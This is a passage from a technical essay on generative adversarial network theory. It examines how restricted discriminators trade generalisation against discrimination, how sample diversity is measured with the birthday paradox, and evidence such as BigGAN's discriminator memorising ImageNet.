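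Every other discriminator is close to some centre. Its value of $\phi$ differs from the centre's by at most $\varepsilon/8$ on every image, so its averages over the sample and over the full distribution each differ from the centre's by at most $\varepsilon/8$. Its total error is then at most $\varepsilon/4+\varepsilon/8+\varepsilon/8=\varepsilon/2$. The generated images add at most another $\varepsilon/2$. Each discriminator's gap therefore changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the largest gap.

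The part of the argument about real images does not depend on the generator, so the same training set works for every generator in a training run. Arora and colleagues extend the guarantee to $K$ successive generators as long as $\log K \le p$.

### How many images the theorem requires

Keeping track of the constants shows what the theorem means for real networks. Take the Wasserstein loss with scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $L=1{,}000$. At most $(24L/\varepsilon)^p = 240{,}000^p$ small balls cover the weights, and the failure probability for one centre is at most $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/8)$. The product falls below $e^{-p}$ when

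$$m \approx \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,(\ln 240{,}000 + 1)\,p \approx 10{,}700\,p$$

A discriminator with a million weights would need about 11 billion real images. The 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet would be enough for a discriminator with about 110 weights. Raising $L$ to a million would increase the number of images needed by only about half.

The theorem establishes that the number of images required grows in proportion to the number of weights for the neural net distance, whereas for $W_1$ it grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. It does not show that the discriminators people train generalise from the data sets they have. Its guarantee covers the worst case, over every possible distribution and every setting of the weights, so real networks may need far fewer images.

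The table compares the main distances using the requirements that Huang and colleagues collected and, for total variation, a result from *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017).

| Distance | Functions the discriminator may use | Images needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | all continuous functions with bounded values | no finite number is enough |
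| $W_1$ | all 1-Lipschitz functions | about $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$ |
| Kernel distance | combinations of a fixed similarity function, with limited total size | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Neural net distance | networks with $p$ weights | about $p/\varepsilon^2$ |

Kernel distances need the fewest images to estimate. A kernel is a formula for how similar two images are, and the best discriminator that can be built from it has an exact solution, so no discriminator network has to be trained. But kernel distances with generic kernels work badly for generating images. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which generators trained this way produced visible artefacts even on handwritten digits. They also cite a proof that the squared kernel distance between two Gaussians with different means can shrink towards 0 as the dimension grows, while the KL divergence between them stays the same. Being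 easy to estimate is therefore not what makes a distance good for generating images, and the second premise can be true without doing much to explain sample quality.

The table also shows a difference between two kinds of restriction. A Lipschitz constraint alone gives $W_1$, which requires exponentially many images. So the constraint that guarantees a useful gradient in the theorem of Zhou and colleagues does not secure the second premise. Limiting the number of weights does secure it, but does not guarantee a useful gradient.

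A limit on the size of the weights might provide both, since small weights make a function smooth and also leave fewer functions to choose from. Zhang and colleagues give a bound of this kind in which the number of weights does not appear. For each layer, it depends on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and on the sum of the lengths of the rows of its weight matrix. They suggest that the bound may explain why spectral normalisation works, but spectral normalisation fixes only the spectral norm. A layer with 1,000 outputs and a spectral norm of 1 can still have row lengths that add up to 1,000, so the bound may remain very large for wide networks.

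### Large enough to discriminate, small enough to generalise

A set of discriminators that contains only a constant function would generalise perfectly from one image, because its distance is always 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the set to be discriminative, meaning that its distance is 0 only when the two distributions are the same.

Even a small set of functions can meet this requirement. On a bounded region, the functions that a single neuron can compute are enough, such as $\max(w\cdot x+b,\,0)$ for every choice of $w$ and $b$. If each of these functions has the same average under two distributions, so does every weighted sum of them. These sums are networks with one hidden layer of any width, which can approximate any continuous function. Every continuous function therefore has the same average under both distributions, so the distributions are the same.

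In the earlier toy case, the real data are at −1 and +1 and the collapsed generator produces only 0. Every linear score has the same average on the real and generated data, but the single neuron $\max(x,0)$ averages ½ on the real data and 0 on the generated data.

A discriminator with a single neuron also generalises well. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for inputs and weights of length at most 1, the neural net distance between the learned generator and the true distribution exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most $C/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training samples, plus any error from training that stops short of the optimum. For 99% confidence, $C$ is about 14.2, so with 50,000 images $C/\sqrt m$ is about 0.064. The bound does not depend on the size of the generator.

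This class passes both tests, but a small neural net distance may still be weak evidence that two distributions are close. Zhang and colleagues also bound the bounded Lipschitz distance, a stronger distance that allows every 1-Lipschitz function with values between −1 and 1. For single neurons in $d$ dimensions, their upper bound is the neural net distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$, up to constants and logarithms. Ignoring those factors, a neural net distance of 0.001 in 3,072 dimensions guarantees only that the bounded Lipschitz distance is below about 0.996, when its largest possible value is 2.

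Larger networks give a stronger distance but need more images, which is the trade-off in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. They credit existing GAN methods with a good balance, on the evidence that both formal properties hold. A single neuron has both properties too, so this evidence does not identify the network size at which samples look good. The theorem of Arora and colleagues also implies that the neural net distance cannot distinguish the real distribution from a generator that produces only about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ different images.

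Recent theory makes the trade-off less strict. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review a bound that uses one set of functions, $\mathcal F$, to train the generator and another, $\mathcal H$, to judge it. $\mathcal H$ contains all functions with a given degree of smoothness $\beta$. The judged distance between the real and the learned distribution is at most the sum of these terms:

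- twice the largest error that $\mathcal F$ makes in approximating a function in $\mathcal H$, which shrinks as the discriminator grows;
- the smallest distance from the training images that any generator in its class can reach, which is 0 for a large enough generator;
- the error from having finitely many real images, as $\mathcal F$ or $\mathcal H$ measures it, whichever is smaller;
- twice the error from using finitely many generated images, which grows with the combined size of the two networks;
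- the amount by which training misses the optimum.

In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a larger discriminator class always raises the limit on the error from real images. Here that error stops growing once it reaches the error for $\mathcal H$, which does not depend on the discriminator. A larger discriminator still requires more generated images, but producing them takes only computing time. Jiao and colleagues combine these terms in a theorem where the discriminator's width times depth grows like $\sqrt n\,\log^2 n$ with the number $n$ of real images. The theorem requires at least $n^{2+2\beta/d}$ generated images, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is more than 2.5 billion for $n=50{,}000$.

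In a second version, the theorem limits the norm of the discriminator's weights but not their number, so the discriminator can be arbitrarily wide. A small network is therefore only one of the ways to satisfy the second premise.

As in the older theorems, the error shrinks slowly when the dimension is high. For $\beta=1$ it shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, which is 0.996 for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions. If the images occupy a 20-dimensional set, Jiao and colleagues' result for low-dimensional data replaces $d$ with 20, and the factor becomes 0.58. The theorems also take the outcome of training as given, so they don't address the fifth premise.

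### The restricted distance as a match of averages

It is still unclear what a generator achieves by making this distance small. Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, answer the question for the original GAN with a restricted discriminator. Suppose that the set $\mathcal F$ is a linear space, so that it contains every sum and every multiple of its members. They prove that the GAN then solves

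$$\min_G \; \min_{Q\in\mathcal P_{\mathcal F}} JS(p_{gen}, Q)$$

where $\mathcal P_{\mathcal F}$ contains every distribution $Q$ that gives each function in $\mathcal F$ the same average as the real data do. Statisticians call such averages moments. The generator still minimises a Jensen-Shannon divergence, but its target is now a whole set of distributions, and the real one is only one of them.

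In the toy case, if $\mathcal F$ consists of the linear functions, then $\mathcal P_{\mathcal F}$ contains every distribution with mean 0. This includes the distribution of the collapsed generator, which always outputs 0, so its divergence is 0. Now suppose that we add the function $x^2$ to $\mathcal F$ and that the data can only take values in the interval $[-1, 1]$. A distribution in $\mathcal P_{\mathcal F}$ must then have mean 0 and variance 1, and the only such distribution on that interval is the real one.

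If $\mathcal F$ is convex but not a linear space, the generator is penalised for mismatched averages instead of having to match them exactly. The proof exchanges a minimum over $Q$ with a maximum over discriminators, which requires the set of discriminators to be convex. Networks used in practice do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. Farnia and Tse show that the average of a limited number of networks can approximate any function in the networks' convex hull, which suggests using several discriminators together. For a single network, describing the objective as matching averages is an idealisation.

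They use the same method to find out what the original GAN minimises when its discriminator has a slope limit. The answer is a mixture of the two ideal distances:

$$d(p_{gen},p_{real}) = \min_Q \; W_1(p_{gen},Q) + JS(Q,p_{real})$$

The mixture can account for a difference by moving mass towards the real data, which adds to the total in proportion to the distance, or by leaving the mass in place, which adds the divergence. For the two points at 0 and $t$, the minimum is $|t|$ up to $|t| = \tfrac12\log 2 \approx 0.35$. Beyond that it is $\log 2 + \tfrac12\log(1-e^{-2|t|})$, which is 0.62 at $t=1$ and about $\log 2\approx 0.69$ at $t=5$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence alone is 0.69 for every nonzero $t$. The mixture therefore gives the generator a useful gradient when it is close to the data, but very little when it is far away.

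Farnia and Tse compared the two kinds of discriminator by training DCGANs on bedroom photographs. When the discriminator used batch normalisation but had no slope limit, the estimated divergence stayed near its maximum, and the samples collapsed after about 110,000 generator steps. With spectral normalisation, the estimate fell steadily and the samples looked better. Both discriminators were finite networks, so a bounded number of weights was not enough to give the loss a useful trend. Farnia and Tse judged the samples by eye, and changing the normalisation may have affected how the discriminator trained as well as what it could compute.

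Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, extend this duality to discriminators that correct an already trained generative model, such as a diffusion model. A richer set of discriminators has two opposite effects on their bound on the corrected model's error. It allows more correction, which lowers the bound, but it also has a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels, which raises the bound. They recommend regularised discriminators over the most expressive ones. The trade-off is the same as that of Zhang and colleagues, though here no generator is trained against the discriminator.

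### A poor estimate or a better objective

Huang and colleagues argue for the restricted distance from the purpose of a generator, which is to produce realistic and varied samples. Nobody has a formula for that goal, so a training objective has to represent it indirectly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence offers no way to specify which differences between images matter more. $W_1$ does, through the choice of distance between two images, which is usually the distance between their pixels. With a restricted discriminator, the architecture plays this role because it determines which differences are easy to detect.

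They support this with an analogy to structured prediction, the task of predicting an output with many parts, such as a sentence or a labelled image. If the output is a string of $T$ bits, the 0-1 loss is 1 if any bit is wrong and 0 otherwise, while the Hamming loss is the share of bits that are wrong. With one mistake in 20 bits, the 0-1 loss is 1, the same as if every bit were wrong, but the Hamming loss is 0.05. Osokin and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues cite, showed that in the worst case the number of examples needed is proportional to $2^T/\varepsilon^2$ for the 0-1 loss and to $T/\varepsilon^2$ for the Hamming loss. For 20 bits, these differ by a factor of about 50,000.

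The 0-1 loss corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays at its maximum until the distributions overlap. The Hamming loss corresponds to a weaker distance that shrinks as the distributions get closer, even before they overlap. Huang and colleagues note that the analogy has limits. The results of Osokin and colleagues are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, hold only under particular assumptions about the learning method, and are not straightforward to extend to generative models.

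The Hamming loss is easier to learn from and is still 0 only when the prediction is completely right. But the neural net distance can be close to 0 when the distributions differ greatly, and this difference matters for the third premise. The analogy is a good argument for $W_1$ over the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but a weaker one for a restricted network over $W_1$.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the discriminator's architecture more directly, using a generator that consists of 100 adjustable images. They trained it on handwritten digits against three discriminators, all with a gradient penalty. Against a linear discriminator, all 100 images became the average of the training set, as expected from a discriminator that only compares averages. Against a fully connected network, most were blurry or unrecognisable. Against a convolutional network, none were blurry and most were recognisable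 digits. The generator was the same each time and had no architecture, so the difference must come from the discriminator. This suggests that the restriction has to be of a suitable kind, since the weakest discriminator did worst.

Another test measured the distance between digits and rotated or noisy copies of them. With the Jensen-Shannon form of the loss, the distance soon reached its maximum as the rotation increased, except for the linear discriminator. With the Wasserstein form, it kept rising for all three architectures. The linear discriminator could not detect added noise, because noise leaves the average image unchanged.

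Their two larger experiments compare a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the training data. For the first, they collected 1,585 handwritten images of the digit 8 at a resolution of 512×512, or 262,144 pixels. The strokes are thin, so two eights share few pixels, and a pixelwise distance is a poor measure of how alike they are. The two models had nearly the same architecture, and each took 16 random inputs. The GAN's digits were sharp and realistic at 32×32, 128×128 and 512×512 pixels. The VAE's tended to be blurry at high resolution, and some looked like the average of two eights.

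The second experiment tests whether a model can learn the rule that five digits must add up to 25. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit sequences, 5,631 do. Huang and colleagues held out 20% of these and trained a GAN and a VAE on images of the rest, each a row of five handwritten digits. A classifier then read the generated digits and added them up. The GAN's sums clustered around 25, though many missed it, while the VAE's were more spread out and not centred on 25. The GAN covered more of both the training and the held-out sequences than the VAE did. The VAE covered fewer than a baseline that picked each digit independently.

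Both results favour the GAN, but neither compares a restricted discriminator with an unrestricted one. The VAE has no discriminator, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of its blur to its assumption of Gaussian pixel errors. The closest comparison is the generator they trained on a directly computed Wasserstein distance, which failed on CIFAR-10, where Wasserstein GANs succeed. That generator used small batches and pixel distances, so it could have failed because it had too few images, a poor measure of similarity, or both. Only a failure caused by the similarity measure would show that the restricted distance is a better objective and not just easier to estimate.

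## What a restricted discriminator cannot detect

Good samples need diversity as well as fidelity, and the theorem behind the second premise counts against the third premise on diversity. If a restricted discriminator can barely distinguish a large enough sample of real images from the full distribution, then a generator that can produce only the images in that sample scores almost as well as a perfect one.

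Arora and colleagues state this as a corollary. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of real images, and let $\hat\mu$ be a generator that picks at random from a fixed list of $m$ images, each a random draw from $\mu$. If $m$ is large enough, the average of $\phi(1-D)$ over the list is within $\varepsilon$ of its average over $\mu$, for every discriminator $D$ in the class at once. No discriminator can then do better than

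$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi(D)] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu}[\phi(1-D)] - 2\phi(\tfrac12) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\phi(D)+\phi(1-D)\big] - 2\phi(\tfrac12) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The last step holds because $\phi$ is concave, so $\phi(t)+\phi(1-t)$ is never more than $2\phi(\tfrac12)$. For a discriminator with $p$ weights, a list of about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ images is long enough. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because its size limits it. The list need not contain any training images, so searching for copies of the training data would not expose the generator.

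Suppose a discriminator has ten million weights and uses the Wasserstein loss, with the same tolerance of 0.1 and $L=1{,}000$ as before. A list of about 2,500 images per weight is enough, or 25 billion images in all. The earlier calculation required about 10,700 images per weight because the real and generated samples each used up half of the tolerance, whereas here only the list contributes an error. With a tolerance of 0.01, the list must contain about 3 trillion images.

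Few people would call a generator that produces 25 billion different photographs collapsed. The corollary also doesn't show whether a generator of ordinary size could produce such a list. Arora and colleagues do construct a single network that no discriminator with $p$ weights can distinguish from the real data, but its size grows like $p^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is $10^{16}$ weights in this example even without the logarithms and constants. The corollary shows that a lack of diversity can go undetected, but not that training would lead to one. It also leaves open whether a much shorter list would go undetected.

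### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox to check whether trained GANs produce too few distinct images, since nobody can sort through millions of generated images. If $s$ images are random draws from $N$ equally likely ones, the probability that all of them differ is about $e^{-s^2/2N}$, which falls to one half when $s$ is about $1.18\sqrt N$. For example, with 365 possible birthdays, a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share one.

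Two generated images are never identical in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any of them show the same image. The program compared pixels for faces and the features of a trained classifier for CIFAR-10. If batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate at least half the time, Arora and Zhang estimate that the generator can produce $s^2$ distinct images.

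On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, they tested DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs, and ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder to map images back to random inputs. On CIFAR-10, they used a Stacked GAN, which generates images of a requested category, and tested each category separately.

| Model and images | Size of the data set | Batch size with duplicates | Estimated distinct images |
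|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 200,000 | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs, faces | 200,000 | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars and frogs | 6,000 each | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 6,000 each | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 6,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 6,000 | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 6,000 each | 500 | 250,000 |

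The closest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators were not just repeating their training data. ALI did best on faces, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* that the training objective of GANs with an encoder, like ALI, can also be nearly optimal when the generator produces few distinct images.

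Arora and Zhang then changed only the size of a DCGAN's discriminator. They raised the number of channels in its first layer from 16 to 128 and scaled the later layers in proportion, which makes the network about 64 times as large. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test and suggest that beyond some point extra channels may add little unless the network also gets deeper.

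The growth matches the corollary, but the amounts do not. If their filters are 5 by 5 pixels, these discriminators have between about 270,000 and 17 million weights. At a tolerance of 0.1, the corollary guarantees that a list of 160,000 images will go undetected only for discriminators with up to about 60 weights. Either the worst-case bound is very loose for photographs, so that a short list can go undetected even by these discriminators, or they were large enough to detect the lack of diversity but were not trained well enough to do so. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because enlarging the discriminator under unchanged settings also changes how fast it learns.

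### What the test can and cannot count

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* points out that the birthday calculation assumes all images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over an enormous number of others. A batch of 20 then contains that image at least twice with a probability of 61%, so the test would estimate only about 400 distinct images. They reply that such unevenness is itself a failure, which is fair, but it is a different failure from producing few distinct images. Their paper also contains a theorem that uses the rate of duplicates to put an upper limit on how many images carry nearly all the probability. The proof assumes that the probability is spread evenly over those images, so it does not cover their example.

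The assumption that all the images are equally likely fits the faces fairly well. Half of the batches of 400 contained duplicates, which under this assumption implies about 115,000 distinct images. In that case, 83% of batches of 640 should contain duplicates, and Arora and Zhang found them in 90%.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a duplicate. CelebA's 200,000 photographs show only about 11,000 people. A batch of 400 real photographs contains 79,800 pairs, and if every person appeared equally often, about seven of those pairs would show the same person. Real data would therefore fail the test if any two photographs of the same person counted as duplicates, so the result depends on how strict the human judge is. Arora and Zhang argue that a better automatic measure could only find more duplicates and so lower the estimates. That is true of the program that selects the pairs, but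 a stricter human judge could accept fewer duplicates and so raise the estimates.

The test also needs sharp images. Samples from a variational autoencoder trained on faces were too blurry for a person to tell whether two matched, and on CIFAR-10 the most similar pairs from a DCGAN were mostly blobs. When a DCGAN was trained on 3 million bedroom photographs, 43 of 900 samples (about 5%) were broken images with the same noise pattern. Among the clean samples, even the most similar pairs did not look alike. Apart from the repeated broken image, the results on this data set, the only large one, gave no sign that the generator was limited to a small set of images.

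*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) later applied the test with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, in place of the human judge. It estimated that a generator trained on 20,000 images could produce about 60,000 distinct faces. The paper compares this ratio of three with 0.8 for DCGAN and 5 for ALI, but its estimate counts distinct people, while Arora and Zhang counted distinct pictures. All these measurements are of GANs from 2018 or earlier, and because measured diversity grew with discriminator size, they may not apply to the much larger networks that followed.

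### When a small distance does guarantee diversity

The corollary allows the generator to be any distribution at all, including an arbitrary list. A real generator is a network with limits of its own, and Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, show that these limits can rescue the third premise. They ask only that the discriminators be strong against one class of generators $\mathcal G$. Their condition, restricted approximability, is that for every generator $q$ in the class and the real distribution $p$,

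$$\gamma_L\big(W_1(p,q)\big) \;\lesssim\; d_{\mathcal F}(p,q) \;\lesssim\; \gamma_U\big(W_1(p,q)\big)$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors, and $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ are increasing functions that are 0 at 0. The left half rules out mode collapse, because a small neural net distance then forces a small $W_1$. The number of images required can still be moderate, since the discriminator class remains small.

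Gaussian distributions show how much the generator class matters. Zhang and colleagues' bound for discriminators with a single neuron was almost empty in 3,072 dimensions, because it had to cover every pair of distributions. If both distributions are Gaussians whose means are not too large, Bai and colleagues prove that the same neurons give a distance of at least about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{\sigma_{min}}{\sigma_{max}}\,W_1(p,q)$$

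where $\sigma_{min}$ and $\sigma_{max}$ are the smallest and largest standard deviations allowed in any direction. For round Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. A neural net distance of 0.001 then means that $W_1$ is at most about 0.055, up to a constant.

For neural network generators, they start with networks that one can run backwards. Such a generator has as many random inputs as outputs, every weight matrix has an inverse of limited size, and the activation function always has a positive slope. Running the generator backwards recovers the random input behind an image, and with it a formula for the image's probability density. A discriminator with two more layers than the generator can therefore compute $\log p - \log q$ for any two distributions in the class, and the gap in that function's average score is

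$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p}{q}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log\frac{p}{q}\Big] = KL(p\,\|\,q)+KL(q\,\|\,p)$$

The neural net distance is the largest gap that any discriminator in the class achieves, so it is at least the sum of the two KL divergences. For these generators, that sum is at least a constant times $W_1^2$, so a small neural net distance implies a small $W_1$.

This argument fails for generators with fewer inputs than outputs, because their images lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the KL divergences are then usually infinite. For such generators, Bai and colleagues require that no two inputs give the same image. They blur both distributions with noise of size $\beta$, add a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\beta)$ to the KL divergences between the blurred distributions, and choose the $\beta$ that minimizes the total. Their distance is the square root of this minimum. With a specially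 constructed class of discriminators, $W_1$ is at most a constant times this distance.

These guarantees have demanding conditions. The main theorems assume that the generator class contains the real distribution. Bai and colleagues doubt that photographs meet this condition for invertible networks, since others had found that GAN training makes the KL divergence explode on real images. Training must also reach a small distance, as measured by the best discriminator in the class, and Bai and colleagues leave finding an algorithm that does this as an open problem. The number of images required also grows like $d^4$ for invertible generators. In 3,072 dimensions, an error of 0.1 would take roughly $4\times10^{17}$ images, even in the most favourable case and ignoring constants. That is far fewer than exponential growth would require, but far more than anyone has.

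*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* reports small but encouraging experiments with ordinary networks. The experiments trained Wasserstein GANs on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane, with two hidden layers of 50 units in each network. The neural net distance, measured with a freshly trained discriminator, rose and fell with $W_1$ during training. The paper's theorems cover neither these data nor these networks, so the distance may track $W_1$ in more cases than the paper proves. But even a small network can check most of a two-dimensional space, and it can't do that for the space of images.

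Bai and colleagues conjecture that GANs lack diversity because training does not find a good solution, not because the discriminator class is too weak. In support, they note that a well-trained discriminator can often still tell the finished generator's images from real ones. On this view, low diversity is compatible with the third premise, and the fifth premise fails.

### Small generators that no feasible discriminator can expose

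Bai and colleagues also explain that they need conditions on the generator because a network could otherwise compute a pseudorandom function, whose output no fast algorithm can tell from true randomness. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this remark into a theorem. The generator in the theorem is small, which fills the gap in the corollary of Arora and colleagues.

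The theorem assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns $m$ random bits into $m^c$ bits for some $c>1$, and each output bit depends on only a fixed number $k$ of the input bits. The assumption is that no polynomial-size Boolean circuit can tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose the real data are strings of 1,000 random bits, and a local generator produces such strings from 100 random bits, using a small network of fixed size for each output bit. The generator has at most $2^{100}$ different outputs, out of $2^{1000}$ possible strings. By a counting argument, all but about two in a million of the possible strings differ from every output in more than 300 places, so the two distributions are far apart in $W_1$. Yet under the assumption, the advantage of any discriminator of polynomial size shrinks faster than any power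 of $1/m$ as the strings get longer.

The birthday test would also miss this failure. The generator covers only a tiny part of the real distribution, but it can still produce $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, distinct samples, so duplicates would appear only in batches of about $10^{15}$.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to continuous data. The real distribution can be the output of any network of constant depth and polynomial size with uniform random inputs, as long as it is diverse, meaning that no distribution on $2^m$ points comes within a fixed $W_1$ distance of it. Another constant-depth generator, with $m$ Gaussian inputs, then stays a fixed $W_1$ distance from the real distribution, yet no discriminator of polynomial size, depth and slope can distinguish the two. This holds even for discriminators much larger and deeper than the generator. More data would not help either, because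 the theorem compares the full distributions. An exponentially large discriminator would detect the difference but would be infeasible to train.

They also built such a generator, using a construction by Oded Goldreich. It computes each output bit by applying the same rule to five randomly chosen input bits. The rule combines three of the bits and the AND of the other two by exclusive-or. A discriminator they trained by standard methods could not tell the output from uniform random bits.

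The theorem does not show that GAN training finds such a generator, and there is no particular reason to expect it to. But if the assumption holds, no proof can establish the explanation's third premise for diversity from a limit on the discriminator alone, even a loose one. The proof must also use some property of the generator or of training, as the theorems of Bai and colleagues do.

### Whether the cryptographic assumption still stands

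In 2022 the main evidence for the assumption was that several broad families of algorithms provably fail against Goldreich's construction. Attacks on particular versions have since appeared. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test that recognises the output when the rule combines an exclusive-or with a majority vote and the connections between inputs and outputs follow a special design. Goldreich's construction, as Chen and colleagues define it, chooses those connections at random. The paper also describes earlier attacks that work on random connections when the output is very long for the rule used, but the assumption only requires the output length to be the input length raised to some power above 1. *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the concrete security of a related rule,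 which matters more for choosing key sizes than for whether any secure version exists.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many hardness results rested. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c>0$. OpenAI's algorithm from the same month also handles conditions on more than three variables.

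Recovering the input of a local pseudorandom generator is a problem of this type, with one set of conditions for each output bit. An attacker can therefore now break every local generator in $2^{o(m)}$ steps. This does not contradict the assumption of Chen and colleagues, which is only that attackers of polynomial size fail. The function $2^{\sqrt m}$, for example, grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so the refutation has no practical effect on attacks. The assumption remains unproved, and a proof would settle P versus NP.

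### Realistic samples without coverage

The results on diversity do not affect the third premise's claim about fidelity. Every picture on the list in the corollary is a real photograph, so a generator that draws its samples from the list has perfect fidelity. Arora and colleagues suggest more generally that samples can look right when the distribution is wrong because human vision may itself work like a network of moderate size.

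Suppose $h(x)$ is the probability that a viewer judges the image $x$ to be fake, and the discriminator class contains $h$. The average of $h$ over generated images can then exceed its average over real images by at most the neural net distance. If the distance is 0.05, a viewer who judges 3% of real images to be fake will judge at most 8% of generated images to be fake. Because the neural net distance generalises from a finite sample, this holds for new images as well as for the training set.

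The same argument does not extend to coverage, because a single image does not show what is missing from the rest. Comparing images with each other can reveal repetition, which is how the birthday test works. For this reason, Salimans and colleagues proposed a discriminator that looks at several samples together. The corollary concerns scores for single images, so it does not cover this discriminator. Even such a discriminator would not detect the pseudorandom generator, which practically never repeats itself.

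Even for fidelity, the guarantee requires that the best discriminator in the class, not just the one training produced, scores real and generated images almost alike. Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen DCGAN did not meet this requirement, even though its samples looked very good.

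## Whether discriminators in practice are too small to win

The fourth premise is that the discriminators people train are restricted in the way the theory requires. If their representational capacity is restricted, so that they have too few weights to memorise their data, they should give similar scores to training photographs and new photographs. And if small size produces good samples, a larger discriminator should lead to worse samples.

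### A discriminator that memorised ImageNet

BigGAN was the strongest GAN for varied photographs when Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) presented it in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. At 128 by 128 pixels, its discriminator has 88.0 million weights, about 70 for each of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. Brock and colleagues tested discriminators from before training collapsed and found that they classified over 98% of training photographs as real, but only 50% to 55% of photographs held out of training, which is about chance. No regularisation method they tried changed this.

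The discriminator's loss also approached zero during training. That loss is computed partly on a fresh batch of generated images at each step, so the discriminator was separating the training photographs from generated images it had not been trained on.

These figures contradict the first prediction and undercut the use of the second premise. The neural net distance is supposed to be nearly the same on a sample as on the full distribution, but this discriminator separates the sample from generated images far better than it separates new photographs from generated images. This result is consistent with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which by the earlier calculation would require about 940 billion images for a network of this size.

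### Why the number of weights is a poor measure of restriction

*GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that BigGAN's discriminator has far fewer weights than the training set has bytes. At 32 bits per weight, the discriminator takes up about 350 megabytes, while the training photographs take up about 59 gigabytes, so it might seem too small to memorise them.

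But a discriminator only has to recognise the photographs, not store them. In principle, a test that accepts all 1.2 million photographs and wrongly accepts 2% of other images can work with about 6 bits per photograph, or less than a megabyte in total.

A short construction shows how few weights a network needs to give any $n$ different images any scores at all. Choose a direction $a$ in the space of images, such that the numbers $a\cdot x_1,\dots,a\cdot x_n$ are all different, and order the images by these numbers. Then choose thresholds $b_1 < a\cdot x_1 < b_2 < a\cdot x_2 < \dots < b_n < a\cdot x_n$ and let

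$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j \max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0)$$

At $x_1$ only the first term is nonzero, so $c_1$ can be set to give $x_1$ the desired score. At $x_2$ the first two terms are nonzero, and $c_2$ can make up the remaining difference. The other output weights can be set the same way, one point at a time, until every point has its desired score. The network has $d$ weights for the direction, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights, or $2n+d$ parameters in total.

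For 1.2 million photographs and the same number of generated images at BigGAN's resolution, that is about 4.85 million weights. BigGAN's discriminator has 18 times as many.

Ordinary training can also produce such fits. Image classifiers can learn randomly assigned labels, which contain no pattern that carries over to new images. A discriminator faces much the same task once its generator is very good. If the generated images had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the labels "real" and "generated" would be random, and the discriminator could label its training images correctly only by memorising them.

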